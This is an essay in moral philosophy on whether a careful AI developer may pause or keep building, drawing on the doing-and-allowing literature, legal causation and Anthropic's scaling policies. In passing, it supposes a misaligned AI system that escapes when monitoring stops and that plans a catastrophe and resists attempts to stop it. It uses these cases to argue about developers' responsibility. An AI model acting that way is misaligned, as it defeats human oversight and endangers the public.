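Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, denied that the difference between killing and letting die matters morally in itself. He described two cases that are alike except that Smith drowns his cousin in the bath and Jones lets his cousin drown. Both men stand to inherit, and Jones is ready to push the boy's head back under if he needs to. Rachels argued that if letting die were less bad in itself, Jones could partly excuse himself by saying that he only stood there and watched, and Rachels thought he could not.

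Other pairs of cases give the opposite result. Most people think that the rescue worker may drive past Charlie to save the two men in her vehicle but may not push the boulder onto him to save them. If Rachels's pair were enough to prove that the distinction between doing and allowing harm never matters, this pair would be enough to prove that it does. Kagan argues that such arguments wrongly assume that a factor which matters in one case must make the same difference in every case. Smith and Jones are both so wicked that any smaller difference between them is hard to detect. Richard Trammell compared this difficulty to telling two wines apart after mixing both with green persimmon juice.

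Some philosophers also doubt that the bathtub cases are equal. Scott Hill points out that Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, while Smith had no chance merely to let him die. Frances Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the child back to life.

The rescue worker is a closer comparison for an AI developer than Smith or Jones, because she wants nobody dead and is trying to save people. Most people think it would be wrong for her to push the boulder, even though doing so would save two people for each one it killed. Building in the standing example prevents only 1.3 points of risk for every point it creates. But as Woollard concedes in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, pairs of cases can show only that people treat the distinction between doing and allowing harm as important, and a defender of the doctrine has to explain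 why they are right to.

Foot appeals to rights to explain why doing harm is worse than allowing it. On this account, doing harm violates a negative right, which is a right against interference, while allowing harm violates at most a positive right to goods or help, and negative rights are stronger. In *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, Liu repeats Alastair Norcross's suspicion that people believe negative rights are stronger only because they already believe that killing is worse than letting die.

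Quinn tried to supply the missing reason. He argued that if others could rightly destroy a person's body whenever they stood to gain more than that person lost, the body would belong to the community rather than to the person. A person's body is their own only if their say over it can override the greater needs of others. Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't single out rights against harm, since one could just as well give precedence to rights concerning the upper half of the body.

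Woollard defends the doctrine of doing and allowing harm with the idea of imposition. A person who does harm imposes on what belongs to somebody else. A rule that required people to prevent harm would also impose on what belongs to them, by putting their bodies and property at other people's service. She argues that nothing is really ours without some protection from both kinds of imposition, which the doctrine gives by restricting the doing of harm and often permitting people to allow it. The protection has limits. Other people may speak near us even though the sound moves our eardrums, and a car can still be mine even if I must use it to take a heart attack victim to hospital. A critic can reply that bodies might belong to people in a thinner sense that is neutral between doing and allowing, but Woollard thinks that this sense would be too weak to capture people's relationship to their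 own bodies.

On Woollard's view, a company that builds imposes a 10% chance of death on people who never agreed to it, and a duty to keep building to restrain its rivals would impose on the company. The second point is weaker for a large company than for a person, since a company has property but no body or life to protect. Quinn's argument also doesn't fully fit the AI case. When the rescue worker pushes the boulder, Charlie dies so that others can live. The people whom the developer's system might kill are largely the same people whom building protects from the rival's system, so building doesn't sacrifice one group for another. They can still complain that a company decided for them. People can waive rights of this kind by consenting, so building would be easier to justify if they had accepted the risk, although a government's approval is not the same as the consent of everyone who might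 die.

Kai Draper would drop the distinction between doing and allowing harm and keep only rights. Suppose you drive your car away while somebody is sheltering behind it from gunfire. On Draper's view, you wrong that person if you are protecting the paintwork but not if you need the car to save your own life, because their need can outweigh your ownership alone but not your ownership and your need together. Woollard replies that your need affects whether driving away is justified, not whether you did harm or allowed it. Draper also argues that negative rights are usually stronger because duties to help restrict people's freedom more than duties not to harm. Liu objects that duties to help also protect everyone's well-being, so the burden of having to throw someone a life preserver may be worth accepting to live among people who would throw one to you.

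Bennett thinks the real difference between doing and allowing harm lies in how many of the agent's possible movements would have led to the harm, and that nobody could care about such a number for its own sake. He suggests that people condemn doing harm more because it is usually easier to avoid. For an AI company, it tends to be harder to avoid, because pausing means giving up revenue while continuing to build can be profitable. Bennett's explanation therefore gives no reason to judge the company more harshly for the harm it does than for the harm it allows. Woollard replies that the number of movements may matter after all, because a duty to move in one particular way takes away more freedom than a duty to avoid a few movements.

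### Harder to justify, or a worse outcome

Quinn accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing without accepting that the world is worse when someone has done a harm than when someone has merely allowed it. The two claims are easy to confuse. On his view, the victim has a stronger right against someone who would do the harm than against someone who would allow it, even if the harm is no greater.

Liu believes the two claims amount to the same thing. Letting someone die involves the loss of a life and of the person's authority over that life. Killing involves both losses and a further evil, unjust interference with the victim's autonomy. Liu considers interference an evil even if it achieves nothing, as when a neuroscientist tries to control someone's mind with a device that doesn't work.

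If every killing contains an extra evil, however, the killings by a rival's system contain it too. In the running example, building leads to fewer such catastrophes than pausing, so counting the extra evil strengthens the case for building. Liu sees the same difficulty in a case where someone could stop John from shooting a victim but lets him do it. He answers that a person who allows harm exercises a valuable freedom to choose how to act, while the freedom to interfere unjustly with others has no value. That might make one killing worse than one death allowed, which is all Liu sets out to explain. A company's freedom to stay out of the race would have to be worth far more to outweigh three additional catastrophes in every hundred.

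## Deciding whether a pause removes a protection

People can cause a death by removing something that was keeping the victim safe. If a careful developer has been holding back reckless ones, its pause might likewise remove a protection, even though pausing seems merely to allow whatever its rivals do next. In the standing example, the developer's presence lowers the risk from rivals by 13 points. The moral status of a pause depends partly on how the developer's presence lowers that risk.

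### The claim to be protecting people

In his November essay, Amodei argued that a company that builds AI carefully can make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist. He calls the mechanism a "race to the top", in which a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition then spreads them. He doesn't use the term to mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Rivals can adopt the safety methods the company publishes, and they may also have to copy its practices to attract the same staff. Its public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the whole industry. In his September essay, Amodei described building carefully as a middle way between not building, which gives up AI's benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers, and building recklessly fast.

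Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about why it lost them. He also considers Anthropic's own standard of safety "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a rival that copied all of it could still be dangerous. Amodei's story is plausible, but he has a strong interest in its being true, and he names neither the practices nor the companies.

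Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, applies the same reasoning to a pause, which the company fears would let the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Its concern is therefore a forecast, with no past pause as evidence.

### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic used to make stronger promises to pause. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept a similar promise. If a model in training became as capable as one that required stricter security, the company would pause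 the training until it had that security.

Even then, Anthropic said in a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, because its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the later rewrite, concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was making a binding commitment, although it had always been able to revise the policy.

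Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in February and rewrote the company's earlier policy. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

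An appendix on competitors contains the firmest promises that remain. Besides the promise to match careful competitors, Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay to do so. In version 3.1, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

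The promise about being ahead treats a lead as time the company can use for caution, and it lapses when that time runs out. A company that instead valued its lead mainly for holding rivals back would be reluctant to use it up.

### When removing a barrier counts as doing harm

The best-known account of barriers is McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993). In one case, a person jumps from a burning building and a firefighter sets up a self-standing net below, but the jumper's enemy takes the net away and the jumper dies. In a second version, the firefighter moves the net to another building to catch two other people. McMahan thinks the enemy kills the jumper but the firefighter only lets the jumper die, even though both remove the same net. A rule that treats every removal of a barrier alike can't explain this difference, so he proposes three tests.

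1. Who provided the barrier? Someone who removes a barrier that another person provided does harm. The enemy fails this test. Anyone who removes a barrier of their own goes on to the second test.
2. Does the barrier still need the agent's effort? McMahan imagines a Dutch boy who sees a crack in a dike and plugs it with his finger. After many hours nobody has come to help, so he gives up and leaves, and the sea floods the town. The boy lets the townspeople die but doesn't kill them, because their protection consisted of his own continuing effort. If he had filled the crack with cement and come back a year later to chip it out, he would have killed them.
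3. If the barrier can stand without the agent, is it already working? The firefighter's net needs nobody to hold it, but it has not yet caught the jumper. The firefighter is still in the middle of giving help, so moving the net counts as withdrawing that help.

Removing a barrier therefore counts as merely allowing harm if the agent provided the barrier and it either still needs the agent's effort or is not yet working. Otherwise, removing it counts as doing harm. McMahan adds that people can act as a team, so it makes no difference if a second firefighter moves the first one's net. By the same reasoning, a new chief executive who halts a company's protective work is in the same position as the predecessor who began it.

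In a more familiar case, a donor has given an accountant full control of their money. The donor learns that the accountant is about to donate a tenth of the donor's income to save lives in a poor village, and phones to stop the payment. The phone call is an action, and people die because of it, but the donor lets them die rather than killing them.

### Disputes about the tests

Perhaps people are judging motives, since the enemy is malicious and the firefighter is trying to save lives. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard responds with two cases that share a motive. In both, a man takes a net away from someone falling from a burning building to save his wife from another. He merely allows the person to die if the net is his own, but does harm if it belongs to that person. Woollard concludes that it matters who owns the net. She admits that many people would call it murder if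 he took back his own net only to keep the heat from damaging its expensive frame. She explains that taking back his net and never offering it would both merely allow harm, but that taking it back is an action, which also matters. Likewise, a company that abandoned protective work to save a little money might behave very badly without doing the harm that followed.

Other philosophers would put all such cases in a category of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes three proposals. Matthew Hanser calls the category "preventing people from being saved" and thinks it differs in kind from both doing and allowing harm. Other things being equal, he considers it morally no worse than allowing harm, but worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the agent. Timothy Hall calls it "denying resources" and thinks the moral question is largely about who has a right to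 them. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call it "enabling harm." They would require people to make greater sacrifices to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and greater sacrifices still to avoid doing it.

These views mostly agree about a developer that withdraws its own staff and computers from the field. Hanser would say it does nothing worse than allow harm, and Barry and Øverland would say it at most enables harm. Quinn and Bennett treat actively removing a barrier as doing harm, as when the Dutch boy pulls his finger out of the dike, but a company can pause by not starting its next training run, which Quinn would count as an inaction. Bennett would also classify the pause as allowing harm, because very few of the ways its staff could spend their time would keep the protection going.

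On Hanser's and Hall's views, other people can still have a claim on the developer's resources. For example, if a government closed its own program of defence against AI attacks because a company had promised to provide one, the company couldn't withdraw as freely as the Dutch boy, who had promised nothing.

If the enemy counts as killing only because the net wasn't the enemy's to take, we have partly relied on a moral judgment about property to decide which cases are killings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if killing is worse than letting die by definition, whether it is worse has only a trivial answer. McMahan's tests can still help sort cases, but to the extent that they rest on claims like this about ownership, we can't also use them to prove that the difference between killing and letting die matters morally.

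A different objection uses the case of a man standing on a gallows with a noose around his neck. An executioner pulls a lever, the trap door opens, and the man hangs. If the trap door belongs to the executioner, who must keep supplying it to hold the man up, McMahan's tests may imply that the executioner merely let him die. Samuel Rickless, who treats most removals of barriers as allowing harm, replies that nothing threatened the man until the lever moved, so the executioner starts the harmful sequence and therefore does harm.

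Rickless's reply implies that McMahan's tests can help a developer defend removing a protection only when the danger comes from somewhere else. Suppose a developer keeps a dangerous AI system inside a sealed data center by watching it constantly, then stops watching, and the system escapes and kills people. The developer can't defend itself by saying it merely stopped helping. Anthropic's old promise to pause similarly protected the public from Anthropic's own models. If one of those models caused a catastrophe that the promise would have prevented, Anthropic would have done the harm.

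### Testing the protections one at a time

A careful developer might protect people from its rivals through its research, its position in the market, its AI systems and its influence on law. A pause affects each of these differently.

Rivals can go on using safety research that the developer has already published, so a pause doesn't remove that protection. But methods can go out of date as models change. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about the risks of later ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a developer that paused for long would eventually be studying the wrong systems, which supports Anthropic's fear that a company that pauses would lose its ability to do safety research. But Amodei also calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. A developer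 that paused today could still study them, so the loss would be small at first and grow with the length of the pause.

A market lead is closer to the finger in the dike, because the developer provides it and competitors will erase it unless the developer keeps working. Part of the example the developer sets may last longer. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Those frameworks could remain in place if Anthropic paused. But the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic caused them. By Anthropic's own account, its policy followed a framework introduced by the evaluation group METR and emerging government proposals, and its rivals could have been responding to the same influences.

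Amodei also expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Suppose a hospital protects its network with such a system. If the system runs on the developer's computers, it needs the developer's continued support, so switching it off would count as allowing harm under McMahan's second test. If the hospital runs its own copy without help, disabling that copy remotely would be like taking the falling person's own net. A pause in development requires neither, because the developer can stop training new models and leave its defensive ones running, although they may become less useful as attackers improve.

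Laws already in force don't depend on the developer, so a pause wouldn't remove them. Anthropic claims that the principles behind voluntary policies like its own helped to inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Legislators and regulators made those rules, so a company that successfully lobbied to abolish them would be removing somebody else's barrier. A pause might weaken the company's influence on the next law. But Anthropic concedes that US federal action on AI safety has been slow even while it has kept competing, and a company that gave up revenue by pausing might find that its warnings were taken more seriously.

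| Protection | Does it still need the developer? | What a pause does |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | No | Leaves it in place |
| Safety research not yet done | It doesn't exist yet | Allows harm by not providing it |
| Market lead and the example it sets | Mostly | Allows harm by withdrawing it |
| Defensive AI on the developer's computers | Yes | Nothing, unless the developer also switches it off |
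| Defensive AI that customers run themselves | No | Leaves it in place, though disabling it would do harm |
| Laws already in force | No | Leaves them in place |
| Advice on future laws | Yes | Allows harm if the advice stops or loses influence |

Protections that survive a pause can't be part of the 13 points in the standing example, because they lower the rivals' risk whether the developer builds or pauses. Suppose the developer's published research has already brought the rivals' risk under a pause down from 22% to 18%. The developer deserves credit for those four points, but they aren't a reason to keep building. A company that lists everything it has done for safety as an argument against pausing is likely to count such protections by mistake.

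The 13 points have to come from protections that would stop or fade. These might be 6 points from the developer's lead and the example it sets, 4 from future research, 2 from updates to defensive systems and 1 from advice on laws. On McMahan's tests, a developer that gives up any of these only allows harm. A pause could partly count as doing harm only if the developer actively dismantled a protection, for example by disabling its customers' defences.

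McMahan was unsure how much such a classification matters. In a passage from the article's last page, quoted in the collection *doing and allowing*, he considers a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than all the extra life that would be lost. Someone who shares his doubt will reconsider the extra three points of total risk that come with a pause, whether or not the developer would only be allowing that risk.

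### A guard who helped to create the danger

The Dutch boy with his finger in the dike didn't cause the leak, but an AI company shares responsibility for the danger it is holding back if, as Amodei concedes, being ahead also speeds up the field. He says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing this against its good influence on rivals, but that its record still supports the strategy. He doesn't try to compare the size of the two effects.

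The decision is harder if the developer also adds to the rival risk it reduces. Suppose its presence blocks 17 points of that risk but adds 4 by hurrying everyone. The net protection is still 13 points, and the rivals' risk if it builds is still 5%. But a pause would now remove both effects, and a developer that wanted to keep only the protection might look for a position short of stopping. Amodei notes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, a point that Mowshowitz uses against him. In second place, the developer might block 13 points and add only 1, leaving the rivals' risk at 6%. If slower work also cut the risk from its own system to 7%, the total would be 13%, compared with 15% for building at full speed and 18% for pausing.

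The developer's past actions raise a separate question. Suppose 6 of the 18 points of rival risk under a pause exist only because the developer's earlier work sped up the field. If it pauses and one of those risks comes about, it will have failed to stop a danger it helped start. Philosophers discuss this as letting oneself do harm, or allowing oneself to have done it. The standard example is a poisoner who can still warn the victim.

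Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* uses Ingmar Persson's names for the two intuitions behind that example. The "self-other divide" is the thought that people have a special duty to stop threats they created, which explains why giving the warning takes priority over rescuing strangers. The "present-self focus" is the thought that what people do now matters more than what they have already done, which explains why the poisoner may not kill someone to deliver the warning.

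Unruh argues that these cases are common in real life, especially when an act's effects come many years later. Companies and governments can be in the poisoner's position because they exist for so long. If a government pays for coal power stations and fails to act on climate change fifty years later, it lets itself do harm, even if everyone in office has changed. Good intentions don't remove the duty. Unruh considers someone who put the poison in the teapot because it was the only safe place to hide it from a "Mad Poisoner", and thinks this person must still warn the victim first. A developer that joined the race to make it safer, but sped it up, has much the same excuse. The comparison is imperfect because rivals, unlike poison, make their own decisions.

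If both intuitions are sound, the developer's history makes a pause harder to justify, because 6 of the 18 points now weigh more than the ordinary risk of a stranger's wrongdoing. But that history doesn't make building permissible, because building carries a 10% chance that the developer does catastrophic harm now, and a duty to repair past damage doesn't permit new harm of the same size. The history most strongly supports repairs that create little new danger. The developer could pay for safety research outside the company, keep its defensive systems running during a pause, and help governments check what its rivals are building.

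Persson doubts both intuitions. He finds it mysterious that the present moment should matter so much, and he sees "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about one's own violations of people's rights than about everyone else's. Jason Hanna raises a further difficulty, summarized in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025). Promising reasons for thinking that letting oneself do harm is worse than merely allowing harm also seem to show that it is as bad as doing harm, and reasons for thinking that it is less bad than doing harm seem to show that it is no worse than allowing harm. Unruh prefers to treat letting oneself do harm as an unusual kind of allowing, with a separate argument for why one's own agency matters. If no such argument succeeds, the 6 points count the same as the other 12, and the developer's past makes no difference to the choice.

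One of Hanna's cases is closer to the position of a developer that is already building. Last week an agent created a threat that would kill five people. Five minutes ago she pressed a button that will save the five but kill one other person. She can now press a second button that cancels the first, so that the one lives and the five die. In the AI version, a company sped up the field, then built its own risky systems to protect against the danger, and must now decide whether to pause, which would remove both the protection and the risk from those systems.

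Hanna thinks defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing would have to say that an agent who has pressed the first button must press the second. Pressing the first was wrong, and it would be odd to forbid someone to start a harmful process but allow them to leave it running when they could easily stop it. Unruh sees a case for the opposite answer, because the five are out of danger once the agent has pressed the first button, and pressing the second would put them back in it. But Unruh doesn't think the doctrine clearly supports either answer. On Hanna's reasoning, a company that was wrong to start building should pause, even if its rivals then become more dangerous. On the other view, people may by now be relying on the company's protection, and it can't simply return them to the danger they faced before.

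The case also has a third button, which the agent could press at the start to disable the second so that she won't face the choice later. A developer does something similar if it signs contracts or takes on debts that would make a later pause impossible. Unruh points out that if people ought to reverse a wrong decision when they can, they also seem to have a duty not to destroy their ability to do so.

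## Tracing responsibility through a rival's free choice

When a developer pauses and a rival's system then causes a catastrophe, many people would say the responsibility belongs to the rival's staff, because they chose to build the system. Judges often have to test this reasoning when they decide whether one person should answer for a harm that another person's decision completed.

### Choices that break the chain

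The best-known legal account comes from H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré's 1959 book on causation. Lawyers still use its formula, which *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) sets out and criticizes. Under this formula, a second person's act normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if it is "free, deliberate, and informed", if the second person means to exploit the situation the first created, and if the two are not acting together. Lawyers say that such an act breaks the chain of causation, even though the first person's conduct still helps to explain how the harm came about.

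John Gardner's encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* describes a police officer who comes to investigate a burglary and pockets the victim's wallet. The officer would not have been there without the burglar, but a court is unlikely to hold the burglar responsible for the officer's theft.

Hart and Honoré thought that ordinary causal talk works the same way. People who ask what caused a fire take the oxygen for granted and look for something abnormal or for somebody's choice. Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that experimental psychology supports both principles. This is evidence about how people think, but they could still be wrong to excuse whoever acted first.

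In 2007 the House of Lords applied the formula to a man who had supplied heroin to a user who injected it and died. The judges held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the user had made a voluntary and informed decision. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that an addict craving the next dose is an odd example of someone choosing freely.

One exception to the rule is for people with a duty to guard against others. In an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a client's house went out without locking the front door, and a thief took the client's jewellery. The thief chose freely, but the decorator had to pay because he was supposed to keep thieves out. In a case from 1970, a government department took young offenders on an outing to the seaside, where they damaged some yachts. Their choices didn't clear the department, because they were in its charge and their behavior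 was fairly predictable.

People can also be liable for carelessly providing the means or opportunity for harm, such as by lending a car to a friend who is plainly drunk. Gardner's entry suggests that people carry more of the risk when they give others a reason to act than when they only give them an opportunity. For example, an attacker who stabs someone gives doctors a reason to operate, so he is usually still responsible if they operate badly and the victim dies. A burglar carries less of the risk of a dishonest officer's wrongdoing, because the burglary only gives the officer an opportunity.

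### Abrams and Jim

The philosopher Alan Gewirth turned a similar idea into a moral principle in 1981. Under his "principle of the intervening action", a person is not morally responsible for a harm that follows from their conduct if someone else who knows the circumstances then brings about the harm intentionally or recklessly. Gewirth used it to defend Martin Luther King Jr. against critics who blamed him for the riots that followed his civil rights marches, arguing that the people who responded to the marches with violence were responsible instead.

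Gewirth's hardest case concerns a man called Abrams. Terrorists with nuclear weapons announce that they will destroy a city unless Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thought that Abrams must refuse. He meant the case to show that a mother has an absolute right not to be tortured to death by her son, which no number of other lives can override. On his view, if the city is destroyed, the terrorists, not Abrams, have killed its people.

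The principle excuses too much. If the terrorists had asked Abrams only to shave his head, and he had refused and the city had burned, nearly everyone would blame him as well as them, even though their choice would still come between his refusal and the deaths. So Abrams must be excused in the original case mainly because the demand is horrific. That matters for AI companies because nobody thinks that pausing or building is in itself as terrible as torturing one's mother.

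Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, imagines kidnappers who will torture a hundred innocent people to death unless he does the same to one. He argues that he should, though he admits there is more to say before anyone can judge the argument. He agrees with Gewirth that each person is responsible for their own acts in a way that nobody else is. But he compares this to a promise, which only the person who made it can keep, although everyone may have reason to help them keep it. Similarly, only the kidnappers can refrain from their own torturing, but everyone has reason to prevent it.

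Bernard Williams gave a less extreme example in 1973. Jim, a traveller, arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim declines, all twenty die. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, but he objected that utilitarianism makes the answer obvious, because it treats Jim as equally responsible for deaths he fails to prevent and deaths he causes. Williams thought this left out the fact that, if Jim declines, the captain does the killing, in pursuit of his own aims.

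A utilitarian can reply that Williams has conceded the main point. If Jim should shoot, the captain's free choice doesn't settle what Jim ought to do, and may only explain why Jim would feel dreadful afterwards. Someone who sides with Williams can answer that the captain's choice may count against shooting even when other considerations outweigh it.

Jim's position is closer to the developer's than Abrams's is, because the captive he would shoot would die anyway if he refused. But Jim's bargain is much better than the developer's. To match the standing example, the captain would have to threaten eighteen captives and offer to shoot only five if Jim shot ten. Fifteen people would then die instead of eighteen. Many people who would tell Jim to accept the original offer would hesitate over this one.

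### Expecting, helping and encouraging

Even a calm, well-informed decision does not always break the chain of causation. In one English case, a woman poured acid over her sleeping former partner. After months in a coma and a long decline in constant pain, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is legal, and doctors agreed. Both he and the doctors made deliberate, informed decisions. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that the attacker still caused his death, because her attack was the dominant reason he chose it. The Court of Appeal let a murder charge go to the jury and told the jurors to consider whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable. They convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

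The article prefers an approach taken from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which the first person's link to the harm weakens by degrees. The more predictable the second person's reaction, the less it relieves the first person of responsibility. The strength of the push the second person needed also matters. If a slight push was enough, the second person's character is most of the explanation, but this doesn't excuse someone who knowingly exploits that character.

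The philosophy of complicity also suggests that another person's free choice does not completely break the chain of responsibility. Gardner argues that a man who pays a hitman causes the death through the hitman. Accomplices, he writes, make a difference "to the difference that principals make". Blame need not be a fixed quantity either, so blaming the man who paid does not have to reduce the hitman's blame.

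MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, test the point with an arms trader who can sell weapons to a dictator, knowing he will use them to murder civilians. The dictator's choice to kill is free, deliberate and informed. Yet the trader seems actively involved in the killing, in the way a rule against doing harm is supposed to forbid. People may hesitate to say the trader killed anyone, but MacAskill and Mogensen attribute this to how the word "kill" works. They cite Philippa Foot, who granted that having someone killed isn't strictly killing them but thought it morally much the same.

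A person can even be complicit by saying nothing. Donohue (2021), in *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity*, describes a student who explains her plan to cheat on an exam while her roommate nods along. The roommate hopes the student won't cheat but never tells her why she shouldn't. Donohue thinks the roommate bears some responsibility for the cheating, even if objecting would have changed nothing, because people owe each other honest discussion about what to do. Actions can also convey approval, as when a getaway driver acts as though robbing the bank were permissible.

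If Donohue is right, a company that warns of catastrophe while building as fast as it can may be telling its rivals, through its conduct, that building is acceptable. Pausing alone would not avoid complicity either, because a company that paused without explaining its reasons to its rivals would be in the same position as the roommate.

### When a rival builds after a pause

A rival that keeps building usually does so freely, and it is not acting together with the company that stopped. It may well intend to exploit the pause by taking the other company's customers, but it does not intend to cause a catastrophe, so its choice fits Hart and Honoré's formula less closely than the dishonest officer's does. Gewirth's principle still applies to a rival that understands the danger and recklessly goes ahead.

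A rival that believes its system is safe builds it deliberately but without being fully informed. Suppose the developer paused because its tests had revealed a danger in a common training method. If it keeps the finding secret and a rival then uses the method with fatal results, the developer can hardly say that the rival knew the risk. Publishing the warning would make the world safer and make the rival's later choice more clearly its own.

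On Feinberg's view, the fact that everyone expects rivals to continue counts against a developer that pauses. But the rivals were already building for their own reasons, so the pause does little to make them build. It gives them an opportunity, whereas building at full speed gives them a reason to hurry. If Gardner's suggestion about reasons and opportunities is right, the developer bears more responsibility for the rival risk it creates by racing than for the same amount of risk it leaves in place by pausing.

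The exception for people with a duty to guard others hardly applies to AI companies, since none has its competitors in custody. A government with the power to stop them all would be closer to the department that had custody of the young offenders.

None of this shows that a pausing developer can ignore what its rivals will do. A bystander should pull a child away from a falling branch, and should do the same if an attacker is about to hit the child with a stick, provided the risk to the bystander is the same. The attacker is guilty, but his free choice doesn't weaken the bystander's duty. So if a developer has already given less weight to catastrophes caused by rivals because it would only be allowing them, it needs a further argument to discount them again because the rivals chose to build.

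### When someone steals or misuses the system

A thief who copies the developer's model and uses it to release a pathogen fits Hart and Honoré's formula almost perfectly. The thief knows what the model can do, wants people to die and exploits a situation that the developer created. If the formula had no exceptions, the developer would not be responsible for the attack.

But the developer is in much the same position as the decorator. It holds something valuable and dangerous, knows that people want to steal it, and is the only party able to secure it. A developer with excellent security has a better defence than one that protected its model poorly, because it is less at fault. Even so, it created the model that the thief used, whereas the decorator did not make the jewellery.

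Misuse by a customer is closer to the case of the arms trader, because the developer supplies a capability and the customer decides what to do with it. The developer's responsibility depends a good deal on what it knew. Selling a general-purpose assistant to millions of people, a few of whom will commit fraud with it, resembles selling kitchen knives. Selling a system without effective safeguards, when the developer knows it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, is much more like supplying the dictator, although the developer doesn't know which customer will attack.

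### When the AI system itself acts

A misaligned AI system might plan a catastrophe, understand what it was doing and resist attempts to stop it. When an adult does something like that, their choice usually means that their parents and teachers aren't responsible. A developer might claim that its system's choice likewise means the developer isn't responsible.

The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who defended the Hart and Honoré approach, listed the conditions for responsibility to pass from the first person to someone who intervenes. The intervening person must be old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what they are doing, and not acting under pressure from the first person's conduct. An advanced AI system could plausibly meet the knowledge condition, and its planning could be as deliberate as any person's.

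It is harder to show that the system is free and responsible in the relevant way. Its aims come from training that the developer designed, so explaining the act by the system's character leads back to the developer. Parents also shape their children, but a developer, unlike a parent, can run thousands of tests before release and can decide not to turn the system on. The developer could object that it did not choose the misaligned aims. That makes the catastrophe unintended, but the developer is still responsible for it, as a firm is for a faulty machine that it built and turned on.

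Being responsible also means being able to answer for one's actions by offering a justification or an excuse. Nobody has established that AI systems can do more than produce the words of one. If a system cannot, treating its decision as ending its builders' responsibility would leave nobody to answer for the deaths of most of humanity.

Courts already attribute what a machine does to the person who set it. Gardner points out that someone who kills with a spring-gun, a gun rigged to fire at intruders, kills directly, even if the mechanism leaves something to chance. So does someone who kills through a person they have drugged or deceived. The mechanism's complexity makes no difference either. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a magician's box containing millions of mechanisms that nobody understands. If you press the button knowing that it will leave a spectator dead, you have killed the spectator.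 Being unable to explain how its neural network reached a decision doesn't put a developer in a better position, although the developer, unlike the person pressing the button, only risks killing someone.

In another of their cases, which they adapt from Frances Kamm, a community considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI will prevent the driver from stopping for a pedestrian whenever running the pedestrian over would save more patients. Buying the ambulance would give everyone in the community a better chance of surviving. MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would still be wrong, for the same reason that it would be wrong for a human driver to run the pedestrian over. The machine has no moral responsibility, so the constraint applies to the people who put it on the road.

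A future AI system might meet every one of Glanville Williams's conditions, but its developer would still not be clear of responsibility. The young offenders also had wills of their own, and the department in charge of them was still answerable for the damage to the yachts. A rival can't blame its own AI system for a catastrophe either, so a developer that paused has a stronger case for saying that the harm was the rival's doing.

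### Using the same rule for both options

The developer's 10% share in the standing example includes every catastrophe its own system causes, whoever is directing the system. Suppose 6 of those percentage points come from the system acting on misaligned aims and 4 from people who steal or misuse it. The comparison between building and pausing then depends on whose choices the developer is willing to take responsibility for.

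| Whose free choices the developer answers for | Points if it builds | Points if it pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 15 | 18 |
| Nobody else's | 6 | 0 |
| Rivals', but not thieves' or misusers' | 11 | 18 |
| Thieves' and misusers', but not rivals' | 10 | 0 |

If a developer says "what our rivals do is their responsibility" only because somebody else made the choice, it must give up the 4 points as well. Critics who blame a company for what thieves do with its model, but excuse a paused company for what rivals do, also need a reason other than the rivals' free choice.

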